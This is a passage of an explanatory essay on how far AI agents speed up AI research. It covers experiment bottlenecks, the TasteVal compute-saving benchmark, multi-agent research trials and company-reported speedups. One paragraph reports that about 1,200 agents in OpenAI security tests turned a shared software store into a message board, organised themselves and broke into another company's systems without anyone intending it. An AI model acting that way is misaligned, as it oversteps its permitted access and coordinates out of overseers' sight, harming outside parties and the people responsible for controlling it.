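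Trammell distinguishes this serial depth from the limit on coordinating agents. Better management software could raise that limit, but it wouldn't make any training run finish sooner. According to Trammell, more compute allows more streams of experiments at once, but shortening each stream takes a technical advance such as faster chips.

Imagine a project with 12 rounds of experiments. In each round, researchers spend 10 days interpreting the last result and preparing the next experiment, which then runs for 20 days. The project takes 360 days.

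| Change | Days needed | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 360 | 1 |
| Researchers work 100 times as fast | 241 | 1.5 |
| The same, and each run takes 2 days | 25 | 14 |
| The same, with 20-day runs but only 4 rounds | 80 | 4.5 |

The speedup from faster researchers alone soon reaches a limit, because the 240 days of running time remain. To go further, the laboratory has to shorten the runs or use fewer rounds. Cleveland's ironmasters had the same problem, because each of their rounds probably took about two years.

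A laboratory can shorten a run by using a smaller model, if the result also holds for large ones, or by spreading the run over more chips, as far as the computation can be split. Greenblatt and Lifland note that five years of training on 50,000 H100s could in principle take about five weeks on 2.5 million, if the work divides well enough among them. They tell readers to ignore the very long training runs that AutomatedCorp's 50 years seem to allow, because a real company with fast agents would still have only one year of chip time.

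The laboratory can reduce the number of rounds by testing several options at once, but it cannot test everything. Trammell calculates that even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, storing every possible version with today's technology would need a structure so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it. The laboratory therefore has to choose what to try, and the choice usually depends on earlier results.

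How much serial depth limits AI research depends on how long the important experiments take. Cunningham and colleagues note that it is unclear what AI companies use their experimental compute for. If most of it goes to runs that finish within a day, fast agents could speed up research a great deal before waiting became the main problem. If the decisive tests are month-long runs, that would happen much sooner.

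### How much compute good judgement saves

A researcher with good judgement about which experiments to run, known as research taste, needs fewer of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how much compute AI models save through one part of research taste, designing experiments and interpreting the results.

The test has eight tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn keep private so that models cannot learn the answers in advance. The tasks include choosing training data, adapting an existing model and making a model resist malicious prompts. The model being tested proposes an experiment, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, runs it on a single H100 and reports back. Human experts worked with the same coding agent, so the comparison does not depend on who writes better code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of H100 time and 120 hours overall.

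Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, with at least two attempting each task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. If a model needs 20 hours of chip time to match what the expert achieved with 40, its compute multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost an average of $282 each, compared with $9,123 for the experts, including their pay. It refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for every model barely changed its score.

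GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The best models' multipliers doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and have doubled about every three months since.

These savings help with serial depth because the experiments ran one after another on one chip. Opus 5.5 reached the expert's result in less than half the running time, although no individual experiment ran faster. If the same saving applied to all of a laboratory's experiments, it would also raise the ceiling on the speedup set by a fixed stock of chips. With an elasticity of 0.5, multiplying effective compute by 2.3 would raise that ceiling from 2 to 4.6, and further improvements in judgement would raise it more.

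Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether extra thinking could replace extra experiments. They made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments until it had produced a large amount of text or the current experiment had finished. The model often predicted results in advance and set conditions for abandoning a run. It became 1.38 times as efficient with compute, at a 53% higher total cost. This is the most direct evidence here that thought can replace compute, but the confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the true effect could be zero.

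Several features of TasteVal probably make the models look better than they would in a leading laboratory. Every task fits on one chip and has a clear score that usually takes less than ten minutes to calculate. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop, and the experts had not attempted the harder version. TasteVal also gives each model its problem, so it does not test whether the model can choose one worth solving.

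The quality of the models' final results has improved much more slowly than their efficiency. Relative to the experts, it has doubled about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 model submissions and found no newly invented components. But they found none in the experts' submissions either, so the tasks may have rewarded good combinations of known methods.

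The models were also worse than the experts at telling real improvements from luck. The best experts began by measuring how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. If agents in a large population did the same, one lucky result could mislead thousands of them.

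Jaffe and Sherburn added their trend to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, which had included only AI's effect on the amount of research labour. If AI ran the entire laboratory, and the trend carried over to frontier research, algorithmic progress would sustain its own acceleration for most plausible values of the model's key parameter. If a third of research spending still went on people, this would happen only for the higher values, and it would not happen at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Leading companies probably spent well over that share on experiments in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If 90% of the rest went on experiments, in line with the estimate for OpenAI's compute, experiments took about 60% of the total.

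## Trials of research agents that share their results

In 2026 several groups gave many AI agents the same problem and let them build on one another's results. TasteVal tested models one at a time, and most estimates of the returns to research are based on human researchers. The 2026 trials are the closest thing yet to collective invention among machines, though few include a comparison group that could not share results.

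### Three communities of agents

*Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild for New Discoveries* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a website where anyone's agent can work on unsolved problems in mathematics. Each problem has a program that scores solutions, a leaderboard, a forum, and a collection of the best solutions for agents to download. The site opened in March 2026. By May, agents had set new records on 11 of its 15 problems, although several improved on the previous best score only in the sixth or seventh decimal place.

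One problem was to find how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions without overlapping. (In three dimensions the answer is 12.) The record was 593. To reach 594, agents submitted arrangements in which the spheres overlapped slightly, then tried to reduce the overlap to zero. Several agents refined one arrangement but got stuck at an overlap score of 0.156. An agent called alpha_omega_agents then found a different arrangement that scored 0.0119, and others improved it. Another agent, KawaiiCorgi, replaced the score with a smoother formula that was easier to minimise. It noticed that certain quantities in the arrangement were almost whole numbers, and making them exactly whole produced a valid solution. Bianchi and colleagues then had agents extend the method to 604 spheres, so only one of the 11 additional spheres came from the open exchange.

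The agents clearly used one another's work, but nobody ran the same agents without the forum and leaderboard. The agents' owners also supplied the computing power, so the results can't be measured against a common compute budget.

*Agora* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports a more closely controlled trial. Thirteen agents with one chip each worked for nearly 12 days, or at most about 150 chip-days. They had to choose the weights of a small language model without training it, using only what they could extract from 141 models that other people had trained. Every agent could see the others' code, scores, failed attempts and untested ideas. The model was scored on how badly it predicted text, in bits per byte, so lower is better. The agents reached 1.899, compared with 3.39 for random weights and about 1.0 for a trained model of similar size.

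About 98% of that improvement came from the first 18 scored attempts, which took about 13 hours. Eight of the 13 agents had not started by then. The next 1,106 scored attempts lowered the score by only 0.03. The best solution built on a chain of contributions from all 13 agents, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that only a matched comparison could show whether sharing made the agents faster.

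In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) had AI agents design linear attention, a problem closer to the daily work of an AI laboratory. Linear attention lets a language model keep a fixed-size summary of what it has read instead of looking back at every word. Sixteen copies of GPT-6 Astra, each with a different scientific background, had 80 turns in total to propose better designs. They shared proposals, reviews, results and lessons, and kept private notes. The team trained and tested 63 designs with about 150 million parameters, using the same compute for each. Its best design scored 1.04 on an index that averages improvement over an existing design across three kinds of test.

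That index probably overstates the design's improvement. On the quick tests that guided the search, its success rate at retrieving facts from a long text rose from 29% to 50%, but on fuller tests it rose only from 26% to 30%. A version with 1.3 billion parameters still beat the old design in every category, though retrieval improved by less than half a percentage point. Liu and colleagues also ran other versions of the team, but the agents in all of them could share results, so the trial provides little evidence about the effect of sharing.

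### Taking the sharing away

*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) did test agents that could not share results. In its team of nine agents, three study results and propose experiments, and six run the experiments. One task was to improve a program that trains a small language model for five minutes on one chip. The team reached a set standard after 34 experiments, while a single agent needed 65. This comparison leaves out the computing power the agents used to think, which was higher for the team.

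Gao and colleagues then tested the system on four tasks with parts of it removed. In the table, higher scores are better except on the last task, where lower scores are better.

| Task | Full team | Sharing, but fixed teams | Shared results, but no comments | No sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a drug's effect on the heart | 0.867 | 0.807 | 0.819 | 0.853 |
| Predicting communication between cells | 0.924 | 0.628 | 0.908 | 0.435 |
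| Predicting how drugs bind to blood proteins | 0.873 | 0.811 | 0.714 | 0.784 |
| Training a small language model | 0.9777 | 0.9833 | 0.9814 | 0.9833 |

The language model's score started at 0.998, so the isolated agents achieved 72% of the full team's improvement. Sharing helped, but most of the improvement did not depend on it. Agents that shared everything but could not reorganise their teams did no better on this task than isolated agents, and did worse on the first one. Sharing seems to help most when agents can change direction in response to what they learn. Some of the smaller differences could be luck.

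### More agents on the same task

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the number of agents most widely, in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. They gave up to 100 copies of a fairly small open model 12 hours each on 12 tasks, such as speeding up code for chips and writing formal proofs. The copies worked alone, in teams of ten with a shared forum, or in one large team. A program scored every solution, and only the best one counted.

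Ten teams of ten beat 100 lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and scored 27% higher on average. They also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried one, by 8–30%. On all four, the single team did worse with 100 agents than with 64. Agents in a team copy one another quickly. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. This helps a small team, but a large one settles on a single approach too early. (The evidence on large teams is thin, with one to five runs for each size, and their forum showed agents only the newest and unread posts.)

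A simple formula explains why several small teams do well:

expected best score = average score + spread × a(N)

The spread is the standard deviation of the scores, and a(N) grows slowly with the number of independent attempts, from 1.54 for 10 attempts to 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. On one machine-learning task, lone agents averaged 52.1 with a spread of 11.8, and teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a spread of 8.5. The formula predicts a best score of 81.7 from 100 lone agents and 92.1 from ten teams, a 13% advantage for the teams. The measured advantage was 17%. A single team of 100 makes only one attempt, so it gains nothing from choosing the best of several.

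In training a small language model, extra chips have helped more clearly than extra agents. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel did no better than one on this task, although they gained 21% on another. In SkyPilot's *Scaling autoresearch*, one agent with 16 chips took about 8 hours to reach a result that would have taken about 72 hours with one experiment at a time. The 72-hour figure comes from a simulation, and SkyPilot makes software for running jobs on many chips. The first trial also compared final results rather than speed, so four agents might still reach the same result sooner than one. But the pattern fits Cleveland, where the supply of new furnaces was the limit.

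Extra chips bring diminishing returns too. In Gao and colleagues' system, two chips cut the time per experiment by a factor of only 1.52, and four by only 2.18, because the agents still needed time to think. *ENPIRE* (2026) avoids part of this problem by giving each new agent its own robot to experiment on, and finds that adding agents and robots together greatly shortens the search for a good way to control the robots. *AIRA_2* (2026) offers a formula for the effect of adding agents and time, but the formula assumes diminishing returns, so it isn't independent evidence for them.

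Teams also struggle on problems where there is little to divide. In *PACE* (2026), multi-agent systems beat repeated samples from a model in only 24% of 360 pooled comparisons. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) gives a likely reason. When all the agents have read the same material, their messages mostly repeat what the others know, but dividing up a collection too large for any one agent does help. Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* reports large gains on tasks that can be split and sometimes losses on tasks where each step depends on the last. The benefit may also shrink as models improve, as Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

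### Failures, scores, credit and compute

A shared record of failures should save agents from repeating them, but in one trial it wasn't enough to help a single agent find improvements. Gao and colleagues gave the agent the team's best program and list of dead ends, then let both continue. The team found seven more improvements in 93 experiments, while the single agent found none in 100. Failures can also suggest new ideas if the record is detailed enough. In Liu and colleagues' trial, one design predicted text better but was worse at reasoning and retrieval. Another agent used that result to work out which part of the design's memory should update first, which produced the winning design.

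Public scores let every agent see which results to build on. In Agora, 194 of the 232 new records drew follow-up work from another agent within six hours. This speed also makes mistakes more harmful, because a lucky result can become everyone's starting point. Gao and colleagues' system therefore repeats any experiment whose improvement is small enough to be due to chance. Agora failed in a simpler way when it ranked an untested idea first because an agent had posted it with a placeholder score of −1.

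Credit gave Cornish engineers the reputation they needed to win their next job. For agents in Agora, it is a guide to quality. A contribution's rating rises when other accounts build on it or reproduce its result, and an agent cannot raise its own rating by extending its own work.

Systems with many agents also need a way to decide which experiments get compute. Liu and colleagues' system gives the next turn to the agent with the highest score, which combines past success with a bonus for agents that have rarely been tried. Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026), in *A Society of Researchers*, use a system more like public research funding for about ten thousand agents. A human "mayor" announces a budget and a broad topic. A few hundred lead agents decide whether to apply, and record their reasons if they decline. Three AI judges score each proposal, one for its method, one for its value and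 one for its boldness. Each winner receives compute and directs about a hundred agents. Some lead agents specialise in trying to refute other groups' results, and they compete for the same compute.

The mayor asked this population to improve the first stage of training language models. One group reported that growing a large model out of a smaller trained one gave the same quality with about 30% less compute than starting from scratch. Several groups tested the claim and did not all agree. Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared their system with unorganised agents or a central planner using the same compute, so it is unclear whether the reviews are worth the compute they use. The system also lacks a natural limit on applications, because a proposal that would take a human scientist weeks to write takes an agent very little work. One small call attracted nearly a hundred applications.

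### Agora and *Lean's Engine Reporter*

Agora is the trial most like the Cornish reports, because it publishes one number for each result, along with the name of whoever produced the result.

| Feature | *Lean's Engine Reporter* | Agora |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Duty | Bits per byte |
| Who measures | An independent reporter | The agent that ran the experiment, with optional checks by others |
| When results appear | Monthly | When the agent posts them |
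| Design details | Main dimensions, but no boiler pressure until the late 1840s | The complete code |
| Poor results | A low duty, without an explanation | The score and code, often with an explanation |
| Credit | The engineer's name | The account's name and the earlier work it used |
| Reward for a record | More work | None beyond a higher rating |
| Time per result | A month's running | About three hours of an agent's time |

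Agents in Agora share much more than Cornish engineers did, and much faster. A Cornish engineer had to go and ask to find out when a rival's engine cut off its steam, while an agent can run a rival's program immediately.

Its checks are weaker than they look, though. Agents posted 165 verifications and reported no failures, but they could leave a failed attempt unposted. Rerunning the same code confirms the score but doesn't show that the method works on other text. Every score came from the same 200 texts, whereas Cornish engines had to work in different mines.

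The best Cornish engines improved for about 30 years, whereas Agora's agents made nearly all their progress in 13 hours. The agents may have reached the limits of the task sooner, since the rules did not let them train the model. But they also crowded around one idea, and after five days variations on it made up more than a third of all activity. Most Cornish engineers also imitated others, but the hope of setting a record gave a few of them a reason to take risks.

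### A thousand copies of one model

Crowding is a particular danger when the agents are copies, because of the shared biases that Trammell warns about. If every agent first tries the change that the model is most likely to generate, a thousand agents may explore little more than a few would.

Wang and colleagues' formula can show how large this effect might be. If any two agents' scores have correlation ρ, the benefit of picking the best attempt is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). The table shows how many independent agents would do as well as 1,000 correlated ones.

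| Correlation between agents | Independent agents that would do as well |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | about 56 |
| 0.8 | about 8 |
| 0.9 | about 4 |

None of these trials measures the correlation, but some signs suggest it is high. Asaria and colleagues cite a study in which about 95% of 4,000 research ideas from language models were duplicates. Agora had 523 pairs of identical scores from different accounts, and in 76% of the pairs the two scores appeared within an hour of each other. Some pairs came from agents rerunning the same earlier work, so not all of them are independent rediscoveries.

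AI may also narrow research by human scientists. Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences for *Artificial Intelligence Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus* (2024). Researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't. But papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics, and the scientists who built on them engaged with one another 22% less. Hao and colleagues' best explanation was that AI draws researchers towards topics with plenty of data.

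This is indirect evidence about research agents, because most of the papers used older kinds of machine learning and people chose the topics. The narrowing is also small. But agents could also come to favour problems that give a quick, clear score, especially if a laboratory uses those scores to decide which agents get more compute.

### Making the agents differ

Liu and colleagues gave their 16 agents backgrounds in different fields, such as adaptive filtering and dynamical systems, along with the mathematical tools and habits of those fields. The full team found its best design, which scored 1.04, on turn 68. Without these backgrounds, the team stopped improving after turn 22, and its best design scored 0.54. The best score was 0.76 when turns followed a fixed order instead of favouring successful agents, and 0.56 when the agents' private notes were erased after each turn. Each version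 appears to have been run only once, so luck could account for part of these differences.

The result for private notes seems to conflict with *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, in which agents did better when they periodically discarded their working history. On one task, the team that did this finished 15% above agents working separately. One possible explanation is that a long history helps an agent develop an unusual idea but also keeps the agent pursuing it after it has stopped working. If so, clearing the history occasionally might work better than keeping everything or clearing it after every turn.

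Midway through the trial, Zhang and colleagues tried to spread their agents across more ideas. They added a display that showed which ideas were crowded and which nobody had followed up, and told eight of the agents to read it first. Within hours, an agent had set a new record by changing a part of the model that the leading solutions had left switched off. But the score only improved from 1.905 to 1.899 over the rest of the trial. The effect of the new display also cannot be separated from that of the new instructions.

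The simplest way to preserve variety may be to share less. Wang and colleagues' ten teams could not read one another's forums, which let them pursue different approaches. Asaria and colleagues have their groups present results at occasional conferences for the same reason. Collective invention had similar delays built in. Cornish engineers waited a month for the next report, and a Cleveland ironmaster might wait two years to learn how a neighbour's furnace had turned out. A laboratory that lets every agent read everything immediately would have to recreate some of that separation deliberately. Using several different models might help, but Asaria and colleagues cite evidence that even models from different companies tend to have similar ideas.

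### Why proofs are easier to divide

Sameness matters less when a job splits into separate pieces and a computer can easily check each one. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher's direction. Mathematicians had known a proof since the 1990s, but a computer can check it only if someone writes out every step in a formal language.

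Such a proof consists of many smaller results, called lemmas. One agent can use a lemma while another is still proving it, because the rest of the proof depends only on the lemma's statement. The checker accepts or rejects each lemma's proof, and an accepted proof stays correct whatever the other agents do. Identical agents can therefore work in parallel without duplicating work, as long as they take different lemmas.

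*WybeCoder* (2026) measures how far this kind of division helps in writing programs that a computer can prove correct. When a team split the work into smaller goals, giving more of the budget to the same team kept helping up to about 1,200 calls to the model. For agents that worked in sequence, starting a second, independent attempt was better after only about 22 calls. Teams also did better on Wang and colleagues' formal proof task, where the best of 100 lone agents scored 19 out of 100 and the best of ten teams scored 55. On their three machine-learning tasks, teams changed the best score by between −2% and 17%.

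AI research is harder to divide because agents have no finished proof to work from and must discover which pieces they need. Their experiments are also noisy, and two changes that each improve a model may cancel out when combined. A result on a small model may shrink on a larger one, as Liu and colleagues' result did. Agora's winning program is a chain of 73 files, each modifying the result of the one before, which suggests that many of the steps depended on earlier ones. Agents could probably have made some of those changes in a different order, but they chose most of them by testing against the latest best version.

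Some parts of AI research are more like a proof, in that an agent can check its own results. For example, an agent that rewrites the code for one operation on a chip can check that the new code gives the right answer and measure how fast it runs, without waiting for anyone else. Large populations of agents should therefore speed up this work sooner than the search for new training methods.

### Collective intelligence and collective stupidity

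Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, are more optimistic about large populations. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of living and working together, such as larger primate groups, language, writing and law, rather than from better individual brains. For example, a Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding the economy those accounts helped to run. Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to come from societies of people and AI agents, and want as much effort to go into building institutions for agents as into building the agents. They also cite their own experiments, in which single models reasoned more accurately when encouraged to debate different points of view internally.

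Petter Holme replies in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* that groups can also make their members more foolish. Holme takes falling returns in academic science as a sign that collective intelligence does not keep growing as more people join. Collective intelligence and collective stupidity might now be roughly in balance, in which case AI agents trained on human knowledge would not get much further than people have. Holme does not forecast this outcome but says nobody has ruled it out.

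The new records on EinsteinArena are evidence against a complete standstill. Falling returns in science are weak evidence of collective stupidity, because ideas can get harder to find even if scientists cooperate perfectly. But Wang and colleagues' trial gives some support to Holme's doubt about large numbers of agents. Teams of ten usually did better than lone agents, as Evans and colleagues would expect, but a team of 100 did worse than ten separate teams. Evans also helped write the study that found AI narrowing the range of scientific topics, so the two sides may disagree less than they seem to.

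Agents can organise themselves. Asaria and colleagues describe how, in July 2026, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's security tests turned a shared software store into a message board. Within days they had coordinators, separate workstreams and rules for vetoing decisions. They used this organisation to break into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, though nobody had intended them to. The incident supports Evans and colleagues' case for designing institutions deliberately, but doesn't show that self-organised agents would be good at research.

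Holme would prefer to stop drawing conclusions about AI agents from human society, because the agents may not keep resembling people. That objection also applies to the Cornwall and Cleveland cases. Asaria and colleagues have proposed a test that avoids this problem. They would give an organised society of agents, an unorganised swarm and a centrally planned group the same research topics and compute, then compare what they discover.

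## Speedups measured so far

People chose the problems for the agents in these trials, and most of the problems came with a score. A laboratory's overall pace also depends on how well it picks problems, how long it waits for chips and how well it combines many improvements in one model. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published evidence on how much AI had sped up its own research.

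*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, the organisation's total labour would have been about four times its human labour. If more workers and shared results were enough to speed up research, the speedup should already be large.

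The nineteenth-century record suggests a smaller effect on progress itself. On most baselines, the best Cornish engines improved one to three times as fast after the mines began publishing their results as they had before. In Cleveland, having more engineers could not increase the number of furnaces. If AI research works the same way, agents should greatly increase the amount of code but have much less effect on anything that needs chips and time.

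### Anthropic

Anthropic's best-known figure is an eightfold rise in the code each engineer merges per day. Anthropic gives the baseline as 2024 in one place and 2021–2025 in another, and the second period includes 2025, when output was already rising. By May 2026, the company's AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the merged code. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

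Kwa estimated how the extra code affects a researcher's total output. If a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, every standard economic model Kwa tried implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled that output. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. A line may also be worth less now, since an AI system may use more lines than a person would for the same job.

In March, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with its Mythos Preview model compared with what they would have produced without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

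The time AI saves on a task can overstate the value it adds, because people also use AI for tasks they would not have worked on anyway. METR (2026) distinguished the two measures in a survey of 349 technical workers. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of some data in an hour, when it would have taken days by hand. But without AI the researcher might never have built it, so the display is probably worth less than days of work. In a more extreme example from Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April that cut one type of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Nobody would have spent four years on this, so counting it as four years of progress would be a mistake.

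Claude does best when someone has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

In a more open-ended project, Claude agents that shared their findings studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work. But their result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models, so the gain for Anthropic's products was probably much smaller than the gain in the experiment.

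The extra work has also created new bottlenecks. People cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, and Anthropic's staff now have far more ideas than the company can pursue. Someone has to choose between them, and Claude's judgement is still uneven. Anthropic looked at research sessions in which a person had taken a wrong turn, and another copy of Claude judged Mythos Preview's suggested next step to be better than the person's 64% of the time. When the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

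METR tried to measure the progress that all this labour produced, using Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

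The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. One possible reason is that the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level, or 1.3 times using the lower estimate. The speedup over working without AI would be larger, because Anthropic's researchers were already using AI during the baseline period.

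These numbers are compatible with the staff poll. If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute were 1, and the two had equal weight, four times the labour would double the pace of research, before accounting for duplicated work. But METR's result could also fit a smaller gain in labour and a weaker compute bottleneck.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against a very low ceiling on the speedup, but it does not show what would happen if Anthropic's stock of chips stopped growing.

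Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. Its own public estimate in August was slightly lower, describing the speedup from AI as significant but still below 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number.

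### OpenAI

OpenAI has published more about how its researchers use agents than about how much faster its models are improving. Willison (2026) describes a company chart showing that the median researcher's daily use of agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, at customer prices. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users' bills now reach $23,000 a day.

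The agents have also become more reliable. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) compares how often they completed research tasks without human help in March and October. The rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

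Doubling the success rate does not double research output, because people still have to finish or correct the failed tasks. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, so people were still choosing most of the directions.

Experiments are a more direct measure of progress than code. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI's compute had also grown a lot, so the increase could have happened without help from agents. OpenAI does not expect overall progress to keep up with its measures of code and experiments.

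In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the number of chips running one kind of training for Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Researchers used more chips for other models, which offset about 85% of the fall, so they evidently had other uses ready for most of the spare capacity. This fits the view that a shortage of chips was limiting research, though it doesn't show how valuable the replacement work was.

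### Google DeepMind

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development at Google. It also found that AI is taking over some parts of the work, but people remain involved.

The following month Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that using AI to help build its successors had been a major factor in the quality of recent models and the speed of their release. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November (Faisal 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). AI now helps Google's researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs, though Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs without people.

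Both statements may be true. Kavukcuoglu spoke after three more releases, and AI may have started to help more by then. A company can also release models more often without improving them faster, especially when the versions differ mainly in how they balance speed and depth.

AI can also speed up research without progress accelerating, if ideas are becoming harder to find. Suppose that without AI, Google's researchers would have made only 70% as much progress as the year before. If AI brought them back to the old pace, progress would look steady even though AI had sped up research by a factor of about 1.4. So AI may have contributed even though Google found that its research had not accelerated significantly by October. METR's estimate for Anthropic could be too low for the same reason.

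### From code to progress

Code output has also grown outside the AI companies. Anthropic notes that GitHub, which holds most of the world's software, received about a billion commits (saved changes to code) in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, about 14 times the earlier rate. A commit can be as small as a corrected typing error, so this doesn't show that software improved 14 times as fast.

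At Anthropic, where engineers merge eight times as much code, measured progress is only about twice as fast. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the company cites, gives one explanation. If AI speeds up only part of a job, the overall speedup is:

speedup = 1 ÷ (share of work unaffected + share affected ÷ how many times faster it becomes)

If coding makes up 40% of the work and becomes 8 times as fast, the work overall becomes about 1.5 times as fast, and even instant coding would only raise that to 1.7. METR's figures imply that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. If the same arithmetic applies there, either coding makes up about half of Anthropic's research work or AI is speeding up other parts too.

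A gain can shrink in the same way inside a single training run. METR cites a 2025 case in which Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system made an important operation in Gemini's training 23% faster. This cut total training time by 1%, which implies that the operation had taken up about a twentieth of that time.

| Measure | Who measured it | Baseline | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day | Anthropic | 2024 | 8 times |
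| Researchers' own estimates of their output | Anthropic | The same projects without AI | About 4 times |
| Share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents finish without help | OpenAI, reported by EconoTimes | March 2026 | 2 times |
| Growth of Anthropic's capability index | METR | March 2024–October 2025 | 1.9 times |
| The same, including models from all developers | METR | March 2024–October 2025 | 1.4 times |
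| Google's AI research from end to end | Google | Its earlier pace | No significant acceleration |

The largest measured speedup is for code, and the smallest are for better models. We cannot treat them as successive stages of one process, because they come from different organisations and use different baselines.

### Mathematics as a contrast

Mathematicians can often test an idea by reasoning alone, without a laboratory or a month-long training run. If experiments hold back AI research, AI should speed up mathematics much more than it speeds up AI research.

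In August 2026, METR looked for signs that several kinds of discovery had accelerated since January. It thought acceleration in mathematics was likely but hard to measure. Researchers posted 743 new combinatorics papers in July, about twice the 2025 monthly average, but a paper may not contain an important discovery. METR therefore also checked several well-known lists of open problems that mathematicians had drawn up in advance. AI had helped solve two of the problems and half of a third. One of these was the Jacobian conjecture, which a counterexample disproved in three or more dimensions.

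One of these lists, by the mathematician Ben Green, allows a rough comparison of rates. Mathematicians solved 13 of its problems between 2019 and 2025, or just under two a year. After Green revised the list in December 2025, mathematicians and AI systems solved two more and half of another in about eight months, roughly twice the earlier rate. With so few problems, chance could easily explain the difference.

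A much longer list contains problems posed by Paul Erdős, a prolific twentieth-century mathematician. Solutions seem to have become more frequent in 2024 and again in 2026, when AI received credit for many of them. METR has no good explanation for the 2024 rise. It also considers the series very weak evidence, because it dated each solution by the year of a paper cited for it.

Even a reliable count of solved problems would be hard to compare with METR's estimate for Anthropic, which measures how fast a score is rising. A small improvement in ability can add many problems to the count at once. If 30 problems were all slightly too hard for the best model in May, a slightly better model in June might solve all of them.

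A high rate of solving problems also cannot last if the list is fixed. If AI solved 30 of 100 problems in six months and kept up that pace, it would solve the rest in another 14 months. Mathematicians will pose new problems, but for now AI is working through a backlog that built up over decades. A count of solved problems therefore cannot show whether mathematics has had a one-time jump or will keep moving faster.

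### Are experiments the difference?

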